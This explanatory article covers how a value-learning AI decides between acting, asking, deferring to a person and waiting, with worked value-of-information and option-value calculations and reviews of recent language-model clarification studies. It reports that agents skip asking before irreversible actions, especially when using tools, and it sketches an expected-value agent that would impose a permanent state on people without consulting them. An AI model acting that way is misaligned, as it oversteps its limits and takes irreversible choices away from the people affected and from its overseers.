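# When an AI uncertain about human values should ask before it acts: questions, deferral and irreversible new choices

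## The choice between acting, asking, handing over and waiting

Value learning is an approach in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Engineers build a system that starts out uncertain about what people value, treats people's words and choices as evidence of those values, and acts on what it has learned so far. Such a system is called a value learner. Engineers who take this approach don't give the system a written goal, because people cannot write down everything they want completely and correctly, and a capable system can do a lot of damage pursuing a goal that is slightly wrong.

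A value learner will eventually face a choice that its evidence does not cover, and sometimes nobody will be able to undo the result. It can act on its best guess, ask someone a question, hand the whole decision to a person, or wait. The right choice depends on how sure it is, how much harm a mistake would do, how reliable the people are, and how valuable their time is.

### From evidence to a decision

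In 2011, Dewey proposed providing an agent with "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, as quoted in the *value learning* entry on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality. (An agent is anything that chooses actions, and a utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for better.) In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned a similar idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

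The AI updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis had before the new evidence by how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A small example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) illustrates the rule. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. The numbers here are invented. Her assistant starts at even odds between "Alice prefers toast" and "Alice prefers cake". It assumes that a toast-lover asks for toast 90% of the time and that a cake-lover does so 40% of the time, perhaps to impress her friends. When Alice asks for toast, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the probability that she prefers toast rises to 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. Then she eats the cake. If toast-lovers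 do that 20% of the time and cake-lovers 90%, the weights become 0.09 and 0.18, and the probability that she prefers toast falls to one third.

All of this depends on the assumed percentages. If the assistant believed that people hardly ever say one thing and do another, Alice's behaviour would be nearly impossible under either hypothesis. Which hypothesis it favoured would then depend on whether it had assumed 1% or 2% for events it had never observed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the output in such a conflict is likely to be garbage, and would prefer the agent to fall back on a broader spread of hypotheses.

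Once it has probabilities, a value learner can score each action by its expected value, which is the sum of the action's worth under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. It then picks the action with the highest score. The same authors describe an assistant that has to book Alice a flight. She has said she wants the shortest one, but in the past she has usually taken cheaper ones. On one hypothesis, an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, and on the other, a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour. The prices are illustrative, and the even odds in the last column are an added assumption.

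| Flight | Score if hours matter more | Score if dollars matter more | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The assistant that maximises expected value books the five-hour flight, although it is not the best choice under either hypothesis. If the assistant could never learn more about Alice, this would be its best option. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent in that position can ignore its uncertainty and act as if it were certain of the average. This no longer holds once the agent can learn more, and here it can, because Alice is available to ask.

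### Four responses to uncertainty

Sometimes the right response to uncertainty is simply to act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a 2026 paper on how language models reason about preferences, has a case about apartments that makes the point. An agent does not know how its client ranks two preferences, but the same apartment comes out best under either ranking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) counts a question there as unnecessary, since no answer could change the choice. (Nor does a question about preferences help if no apartment meets the client's limits on budget and commute. The client has to relax one of them.)

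The answer does matter for the flight, so the assistant can ask Alice how much she would pay to save an hour, add her reply to its evidence, and then choose. This is a query, meaning a question to a person after which the AI still decides what to do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), before asking anything, an assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its later decisions.

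Deferral means that the AI hands the decision to a person, whose choice is then carried out. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over when an operation becomes difficult. After that, the AI's own estimate of the best cut has no effect on the patient. The paper's term for the person who steps in is "mentor", meaning someone who shows or takes the action they would choose.

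A query and a deferral can use the same words. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I book the five-hour flight?" and Alice replies, "No." An assistant that is deferring to her does not book the flight, whereas one that is querying her treats her answer as evidence, probably strong evidence, and may still book it if it concludes that she misread the price. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, describing an agent that seeks clarification as one that "retains control". Querying and deferring lead to the same action if the person never errs about her own interests and the AI knows this. They can lead to different actions when the person might be wrong, or when the AI might be wrong in thinking that she is.

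Existing tests of AI systems only partly capture this difference. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for AI agents, distinguishes a request for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?") from a request for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). The first is a query, while the second is a deferral only if the agent treats a no as final. When agents asked a simple permission question and received a fixed yes, they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the follow-up never included a no, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have treated a refusal as binding.

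The remaining response is to wait. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. At lower probabilities it asked whether she wanted one, and at the lowest it did nothing. Waiting takes none of the user's attention, and her next click may show what she wants, but the meeting slot or the cheap flight may be gone by then. Lin and colleagues point out that in longer tasks, delay may bring evidence about whether the agent needs help, but an irreversible step may come first.

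Researchers use these words inconsistently. Horvitz uses "deferring" an action to mean postponing it, and Plaut and colleagues use "query" for a call to the mentor, which is closer to a deferral in the sense above.

### Irreversible actions and novel actions

An action is irreversible if nobody can later restore the options it removed. It is novel if it is unlike anything in the evidence the AI learned from. An action can have either property without the other, although the worst cases have both and discussions of AI risk tend to conflate them.

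An action can be irreversible without being new or harmful. In one *DelegationBench* scenario, a user writes, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent could move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Both actions are routine for a computer, but only the first lets the user change their mind. Even so, permanently deleting a thumbnail usually does no harm. Plaut and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can repair, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car cannot make up for by driving well later.

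An unfamiliar dish is the opposite case. Neither the diner nor her assistant can say with much confidence whether she will like it, but allergies aside, she can leave it and order her usual meal next time.

Irreversibility and novelty cause different problems. Irreversibility makes mistakes more serious. A slightly uncertain agent may reasonably try a reversible action and see what happens, as the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) observes, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. Novelty makes it harder for the agent to judge how likely it is to be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that two reward functions can lead to identical behaviour in the setting where the AI learned and to different behaviour in a setting with new options. Suppose that Alice's cake was always chocolate. Her choices then fit a love of chocolate and a love of sugar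 equally well, and watching her eat more chocolate cake would not show which it is. The assistant doesn't need to know until a restaurant offers her a savoury chocolate stew. Novelty also comes in degrees. Plaut and colleagues model it as a distance between situations, so an agent can apply what it learned in similar cases, but less reliably as the similarity drops.

Current AI models respond to irreversibility, though unevenly. Pochampally gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ only in whether someone could undo the proposed action. When the action was irreversible, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 16.7 percentage points for the least responsive model and 63.3 for the most responsive. This evidence is thin because there were only twelve pairs, built from three families of scenarios, and some pairs also differed in other ways.

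More worryingly, every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task with software tools than when it only had to judge a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally cannot say what causes the drop, because the two settings differ in several ways, including that the model has to come up with the action itself in the tool setting. Inability to follow rules is an unlikely explanation. Three of the models were 97% to 100% accurate on cases where a written policy settled when to ask, though an AI learning human values has no such policy to follow in new situations.

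### The offer of permanent bliss

Suppose an AI could give people a safe state of intense contentment that is both new and irreversible. Nobody has ever been in this state, and nobody who enters it can leave. The AI has a great deal of evidence that people like being content, but none about contentment that never ends, because everyone who has been content so far could also stop being content.

The AI assigns probability 0.95 to the offer being good by people's own values, in which case acting is worth +100. It assigns probability 0.05 to the offer being bad by those values, in which case acting is worth −1000. Refraining is worth 0 either way. The 5% is the chance that people care so much about something the state would take away, such as the freedom to leave, that they would count it as a terrible loss. It does not include any risk of malfunction, because the state is exactly as described.

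The expected value of acting at once is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 95 − 50 = +45.

A plain expected-value agent compares +45 with 0 and acts. It does not ask anyone, because it only compares acting with refraining, using the probabilities it has now. As with the five-hour flight, but with far more at stake, it treats an average gain of 45 as if it were certain, even though it could lose 1000. Dewey's agent is less short-sighted. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post that explains the design, it scores each possible future with the probabilities it would hold if that future came about, so a future in which it has asked and learned something can score highest.

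The numbers are illustrative, and changing them slightly can change the decision. Acting is better than refraining only if the probability that the offer is good is above 1000/1100, or about 0.91. At 0.90 the expected value of acting is 90 − 100 = −10, and the same agent leaves people alone. The decision therefore depends on a few percentage points of the AI's confidence about a state for which it has no direct evidence.

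The 0 for refusal is also an assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise give switching the robot off a value of 0 in their off-switch game, "without loss of generality". This is legitimate as long as every other number measures a difference from that outcome, as +100 and −1000 are assumed to do in the bliss example. If they were instead values on an independent scale, refusal would need its own value on that scale. Horvitz gives inaction two values, one for when the user wanted the service and one for when she did not. An ordinary life with its options open might be worth +50, in which case refusing would be better than acting, which is worth +45. For people in severe and untreatable pain, refusal might be worth −200, and the case for acting would be much stronger than it appears in the example.

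## What an answer is worth before it is given

To weigh asking against acting and refraining, the AI in the bliss example must estimate how much an answer would improve the expected result if it could see that answer before choosing. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

The agent can calculate it in advance, because it already has a probability for each possible answer and can work out what it would do after each one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the standard formula. Let b be the agent's current probabilities, and let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under them, which is 45 in the bliss example. Then

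value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b).

The sum runs over the possible answers y. P(y) is the probability of hearing y, and b_y stands for the agent's probabilities after hearing y. If asking a question carries a penalty of c, the agent asks only when the question's value is greater than c.

### A perfect answer and an imperfect one

Suppose first that the AI can ask someone who always knows whether the offer is good by people's own values. With probability 0.95 she says yes, the AI acts, and the result is +100. With probability 0.05 she says no, the AI refrains, and the result is 0. The expected value of asking first is therefore 95, and the answer is worth 95 − 45 = 50. In general, a perfect answer lets the agent pick the best action under whichever hypothesis is true, so its value is

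Σ b(θ) × (value of the best action if θ is true) − V(b),

where θ runs over the hypotheses. No question about the offer can be worth more than this 50, which equals the expected loss that the answer prevents (0.05 × 1000).

People make mistakes, so suppose her yes or no is right 80% of the time, whether the offer is good or bad. There are now four cases, because she can say yes or no to a good offer or a bad one.

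| | Offer is good | Offer is bad | Contribution if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says yes | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 76 − 10 = +66 |
| She says no | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 19 − 40 = −21 |

If the AI asks first, it acts after a yes and refrains after a no, for an expected value of 66 + 0 = 66. Acting without asking gives 45, so the answer is worth 66 − 45 = 21. After a no, the offer still has about an 83% chance of being good (0.19/0.23), but the AI refrains because acting has a positive expected value only above 91%.

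At 60% accuracy, her no lowers the probability that the offer is good only from 95% to 92.7%, which is still above the 91% threshold for acting. Acting after a no contributes 0.38 × 100 − 0.03 × 1000 = +8. The AI would act whichever answer she gave, so the expected value stays at 45 and the question is worth nothing.

The break-even point lies in between, at an accuracy of about 65.5%. If her accuracy is q, acting after she says no contributes 95(1 − q) − 50q, or 95 − 145q, which is negative when q exceeds 95/145. Above that point, her answer is worth 145q − 95.

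| Answer accuracy | Probability the offer is good after a no | What the AI does after a no | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92.7% | acts | 0 |
| 65.5% | 90.9% | either | 0 |
| 70% | 89.1% | refrains | 6.5 |
| 80% | 82.6% | refrains | 21 |
| 90% | 67.9% | refrains | 35.5 |
| 100% | 0% | refrains | 50 |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes she makes. Let d be the share of bad offers she rejects, and f the share of good offers she wrongly rejects. As long as the AI would act after a yes, her answer is worth 50d − 95f, or zero if that is negative. An answer from someone who rejects only half of the bad offers but no good ones is worth 25, compared with 21 from someone who judges 80% of each kind correctly.

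### Uncertainty and high stakes are not enough

An AI that is unsure does not always have reason to ask, even when a lot depends on the choice. If both payoffs are multiplied by a thousand, the answer of the 60% accurate person is still worth nothing, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the payoffs and not on their size.

More uncertainty does not necessarily help either. Suppose the AI gives the offer even odds of being good. Acting is then worth −450, so by default it refrains. A yes from the 80% accurate person raises the probability from 50% to 80%, still well short of 91%. The AI would refrain whatever she said, and her answer, which was worth 21 to a fairly confident AI, is worth nothing to a completely uncertain one. (A perfect answer would still be worth 50.)

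A question is justified if some possible answer would change what the AI does. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize the advice as "make your act depend on the answer to a question". This reasoning treats the answer only as evidence for one decision. People may also want an AI to consult them because the decision is about their own lives, even if their reply is unlikely to change the outcome. A calculation of the answer's value gives this wish no weight unless someone has included it in the payoffs.

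### Why free information does not hurt

No value in the table is below zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. A rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) brought it into decision analysis, which people use to work out, for example, how much a company bidding for a contract should pay for inside knowledge.

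The proof is that an agent without the answer has to choose one action for every case, whereas an agent with it can choose a different action for each answer, or the same one every time if that is best. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or give each state the regime that suits it best. Total income cannot be lower when each state gets its best regime. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the gain is zero only if every answer would lead to the same action or the agent already knows what the answer will be.

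The theorem depends on several premises, and an AI that questions people could violate any of them. The answer must be free in every sense, so asking can't take time or let an opportunity pass. Asking must also leave the options and the facts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. A question that changes what a person wants would violate the same premise.

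Another premise is that the agent expects to update on the answer by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Skyrms gives two counterexamples in which the agent has no reason to want information. In one, a prisoner's captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. In the other, a compulsive loser learns correctly and then picks the worst option.

A subtler problem arises when the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she gives "even" a probability of two thirds, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. If the hand points at an even number, the same reasoning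 makes her bet on odd and lose. Had she not looked, she would have declined both bets. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute this description of her evidence, since she could work out the exact position if she knew precisely what her glance had told her. It is unclear whether a vague human reply ever gives an AI evidence of this kind.

Uncertain evidence is less of a problem, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to observations that make something more probable without settling it. But Skyrms shows that agents that follow a different decision theory can have reason to turn down free information, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows the same for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for single probabilities.

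Finally, the theorem is about expected value as the agent itself calculates it. Good information sometimes leads to a bad outcome, and an agent that is wrong about how reliable its informant is can also do worse on average by listening. Suppose the AI in the bliss example believes that a person is 80% accurate when she is 60% accurate. It will refrain whenever she says no, and its true expected value will fall from 45 to 37, even though the question was free.

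### Choosing which question to ask

An AI usually has many questions it could ask. The simplest procedure is to calculate the value of each one, subtract the burden of asking it, ask the best one, update on the answer, and repeat until no question is worth asking. Chajewska, Koller and Parr proposed a method of this kind in 2000 for preference elicitation, the study of how a system should question people about what they want. Their system starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions, perhaps learned from similar people. It asks the most valuable question at each step and stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation immediately is small enough.

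A popular alternative is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The two rules can favor different questions. If Alice's assistant has no idea whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, asking her would teach it a lot. But if every flight has both kinds free, her answer won't affect which flight to book. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent is rewarded only for being certain.

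Looking just one question ahead has its own weakness. In the bliss example, an answer from one person with 60% accuracy is worth nothing. Now suppose there are two such people, whose mistakes are independent of each other. If both say no, acting contributes

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 1000 = 15.2 − 18 = −2.8.

The AI would then refrain, so the two answers together are worth 2.8. An agent that looks only one step ahead assigns no value to the first question, so it never asks. One that plans the whole sequence asks the first person, and asks the second only if the first says no, which happens 41% of the time. It asks 1.41 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each question reduces the total value by less than about 2. If both people have the same blind spot, the second no adds little information and the advantage of planning ahead disappears.

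In 2002, Boutilier treated preference elicitation as a sequential problem, modelling it as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard framework for an agent that acts over time without seeing everything that matters. Here the hidden part is what the person wants. Exact solutions quickly become impractical, especially when the questions are in ordinary language, so recent systems mostly look one step ahead and can miss useful sequences of questions.

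Planning over a sequence also changes when an AI asks. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two designs. In reward learning, the system first learns what the person values and then acts on it. In assistance, a single plan covers both learning and acting. Suppose Alice is out, and her assistant has to cook dinner but does not know whether she would like soup or curry. A reward learner waits until she is back, asks, and only then starts cooking. An assistant that plans for her later answer chops the onions, which both dishes need, and asks when she walks in.

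The assistant also asks fewer questions than a reward learner. Alice may have views on what to use if the shop has no coconut milk, if the rice burns, or if a guest turns out to be vegetarian. A reward learner has to ask about all of these at the start because it can't ask later. If there are ten such questions, each with a one in ten chance of mattering, the reward learner asks all ten. The assistant waits to see which ones come up, so it asks one on average. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) likewise states that learning during the task reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the things its decisions depend on.

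### Tests on language models

The probabilities in the bliss example are given. An AI that talks to people needs a source for them, and in 2026 two research groups used the language model itself.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, which must have a fixed set of answers, it predicts how the user would reply in each case. It then adds an imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again. These numbers go into the formula above. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

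The researchers tested the method on four tasks. Two were guessing games. In one, the agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying one of 100 animals. In the other, it earned 10 for identifying one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and predicted which of three flights the user would pick. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests that the researchers had stripped of details. The agents used for comparison never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold, or had only an instruction to ask when necessary.

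Two games show why confidence alone is a poor basis for deciding when to stop asking questions. In both games, one agent asked until it was 90% confident, even though a correct diagnosis in the disease game was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in the animal game. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the disease game, this agent stopped after nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The confidence-based agent asked seventeen and gave the same answer.

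The overall results are good but less uniform than this pair suggests. Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a demanding comparison, because they picked the rivals' best settings after seeing the scores. When they varied the cost of a question in the combined guessing games, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these results:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best rival |
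|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

At the highest cost, the agent would have scored higher if it had asked nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities should not lose this way on average, since it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs. The most likely explanation is that the model's estimates of how much it would learn were too high. The exact margins are also uncertain, because the detailed results elsewhere in the paper give 7.38 rather than 8.64 for Gemini at a cost of 0.01. When the cost is that low, always asking many questions works well. With GPT-4.1 at the same cost, the agent scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but an agent that always asked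 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the disease scored 14.40.

The method can be no better than the model's probabilities, and small errors in them can matter a great deal. In the bliss example, suppose the person is 80% accurate and the AI puts the probability that the offer is good at 0.99 instead of 0.95. If the person says no, acting still appears to contribute 19.8 − 8 = +11.8, so the AI calculates that the question is worth nothing when it is really worth 21. It would not ask anyone less than about 91% accurate. An overconfident AI therefore asks too little, and it cannot detect the error from the calculation itself.

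Dong and colleagues checked whether the models' top guesses were right as often as their stated probabilities implied. The match was reasonable for animals and worse for diseases, where the stakes were higher. The researchers could not check the full probability distributions because nobody knows the correct ones.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a system that takes a similar approach but does not need a list of possible wants. In its question-answering test, a language model generates five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales these scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities. The model also generates five questions. For each pairing of a question with an interpretation, it simulates one user reply, drafts the response it would then give,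 and scores that response. Any interpretation the model does not generate has no weight in the calculation, so REVOIR cannot account for the value of a question that would reveal it.

Good's theorem compares the best action on a fixed list before and after the answer, but a language model drafts a few actions and picks from those, so the theorem does not directly apply. The paper derives a condition under which asking is still sure to help. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, and that each draft has at least an even chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible action. To guarantee an improvement, the answer must be worth more than about 0.08 with five drafts, or about 0.53 with a single draft, which is what REVOIR used when answering questions. Asking may still help when the answer is worth less.

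The test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly scored 0.495, and REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553 as its average number of questions rose from 1.9 to 5.6. A version that maximised information gain averaged up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. This supports the case for valuing answers by their effect on the action, but the advantage over simpler methods was slight. An ordinary prompted agent scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. Another agent, which drew 20 samples and took a majority vote on whether to ask, scored 0.564 but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at any setting.

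REVOIR did better on simulated cooking tasks, where the user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' profiles as examples, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask about them, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, with roughly one eleventh as many questions. It achieved these results even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, which rules out the kind of planning that Shah and colleagues recommend.

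A question can be unnecessary if the user can correct a wrong answer afterwards. In such cases, REVOIR often answered first and waited for the correction. With the most generous word limits, this reduced the total number of questions and corrections from 5.6 to 3.9, but with the tightest limits the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. A question can also be unnecessary if the answer covers every interpretation. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it listed every actor who had played Santa, and it outscored all the methods that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise long answers. This approach only works where the options can be combined, which rules out choices such as whether to accept or refuse permanent bliss.

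In another test of REVOIR, inattentive users brushed off a fifth of its requests for clarification with replies like "Just go with your best guess." When it had only one chance to answer, it still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared. However, the experiment did not include confident wrong answers, which are worse than brush-offs because they mislead the agent instead of leaving it about where it was, as in the case where it mistakes a 60% accurate person for an 80% accurate one. The users were also simulated. Volunteers who later read the transcripts agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections.

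## How irreversibility changes the decision to ask

In the bliss example so far, an answer arrives as soon as the AI asks. But people may need months to settle a hard question, so the AI has to decide whether to wait. If the action is reversible, the AI can go ahead, ask in the meantime, and undo the action if the answer is no. It can't do this with an irreversible action, because the answer would come too late to change anything. Keeping a choice open has what economists call option value, because someone may learn something useful before making it.

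### The value of a choice that is still open

The idea comes from decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. Henry (1974) made a similar case in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. In each of two periods, a planner can preserve a tract of land or develop it, but land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner does not yet know the future benefits of either use and will know them when the second period starts. The usual method was to replace the unknown benefits with their averages and choose once, a mistake that Fisher attributes to "generations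 of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author". It undervalues preservation, because a planner who preserves the land can choose again later with better information. If P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing, the method leaves out

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E stands for the average over everything the planner might learn. This is the value of information from the previous section, on the condition that the choice is still open when the information arrives. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so a planner who cares only about averages should still count it.

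Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a firm can spend $1,000 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now brings in $1,100 on average, for a profit of $100. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit in today's money is 0.5 × (1,650 − 1,000)/1.1, or about $295. Waiting gives up a year of sales, but the firm avoids building a factory that loses money.

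### Waiting for an answer about permanent bliss

Suppose that waiting a year scales all value in the bliss example by 0.9, and that a perfect answer arrives within the year half the time. With the answer, the AI can expect 95. Without it, the AI can still act on its best guess, which is worth 45. The expected value of waiting is therefore

0.9 × (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45) = 0.9 × 70 = 63,

compared with 45 for acting now. The expected-value agent that accepted the offer at once in the first section did so only because waiting was not on its list.

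If no answer could arrive, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so delay alone loses 4.5. The chance of learning adds 22.5, for a net gain of 18. Economists have used the term "option value" for both the 22.5 and the 18. In *What's the Option?* (2013), Traeger distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's version, the value of learning if the agent waits (22.5 here), from Dixit and Pindyck's, the net gain from being able to wait (18). Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with clarifying in 2005 that they differ. In this example they match only if delay loses nothing, in which case both are 25. The value of learning can be positive even when delay loses more than learning adds, so it cannot by itself justify waiting.

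Waiting stops being worthwhile when the delay factor falls below 45/70, or about 0.64. The value of waiting also depends on p, the chance of a perfect answer within the year. At a delay factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × (45 + 50p), so it beats acting now if p is above 10%.

If the year ends without an answer, the AI can wait again. If each year brings a 50% chance of an answer, waiting until one arrives is worth W, where W = 0.9 × (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × W), or about 77.7. But the silence may mean that no answer is coming. Suppose the AI started with a 50% probability that anyone could ever find the answer. After two silent years, it should lower that probability to 20%, so the chance of an answer in the third year is only 10%, which is the break-even point. Similarly, the revised rule for cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies only when there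 is an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Option value therefore gives no reason to refuse forever. Anyone who thinks the AI should still leave people alone after the third year needs a different argument, perhaps that its 95% estimate was never trustworthy.

A reversible version of the offer shows how much of this is due to irreversibility. One way to read the factor of 0.9 is that the first year accounts for a tenth of everything at stake, so that year is worth +10 if the offer is good and −100 if it is bad. If people could leave after the first year, the AI could accept at once, gain an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 in that year, and then make the same choice it would have faced after waiting.

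| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait a year with no chance of an answer | 40.5 |
| Act now, and nobody can ever leave | 45 |
| Wait a year with a 50% chance of an answer | 63 |
| Act now, and people can leave after a year | 67.5 |

Losing the exit reduces the payoff by 67.5 − 45 = 22.5, which equals the value of learning. The best policy is to act first and ask during the year if there is an exit, and to ask before acting if there isn't.

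This result holds for all-or-nothing choices such as the bliss offer, but when a planner can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning does not always justify more caution now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

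### Partial exits and small first steps

Few actions are perfectly reversible or perfectly irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can get the lost time back. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how far people could undo them if they tried.

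Suppose the bliss example includes an exit that works with probability e when people need it. Acting now is then worth 45 + 22.5e, which is more than the 63 from waiting only if e is above 80%. It is hard to be that confident in an exit that has never been used, and the AI should not assume that a promised exit will work.

The AI can also divide one irreversible step into several smaller ones. Suppose 1% of the population volunteers to enter the permanent state now while everyone else waits a year, and each person's gain or loss counts equally. If watching the volunteers raises the chance of a perfect answer from 50% to 80%, the plan is worth

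0.01 × 45 + 0.99 × 0.9 × (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45) ≈ 76.2,

compared with 63 if everyone waits. If the offer turns out to be bad, the loss on the volunteers is 10 instead of 1000 for the whole population. Even a rise from 50% to 50.4% would be enough to justify a trial of this size, whereas a trial with 10% of the population would need to raise the chance to about 54.4%. The calculation says nothing about whether it is fair to let volunteers take a risk from which mostly other people benefit. Their experience may also be a poor guide to everyone else's, since people who volunteer to give up their freedom to leave probably value it less than most.

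In a trial, the agent learns by acting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If nobody can learn anything about permanent contentment until someone enters it, nobody will learn anything while everyone waits, so the argument for delay instead supports starting small.

A fully reversible trial, in which people spend a month in the state, come out, and report, looks safer still but doesn't test permanence, which is what the 5% doubt in the example is about. Someone who would hate losing the freedom to leave may love a month in which she keeps it. Glowing reports are therefore equally likely whether the permanent offer is good or bad, and the probability that it is good should stay at 95%.

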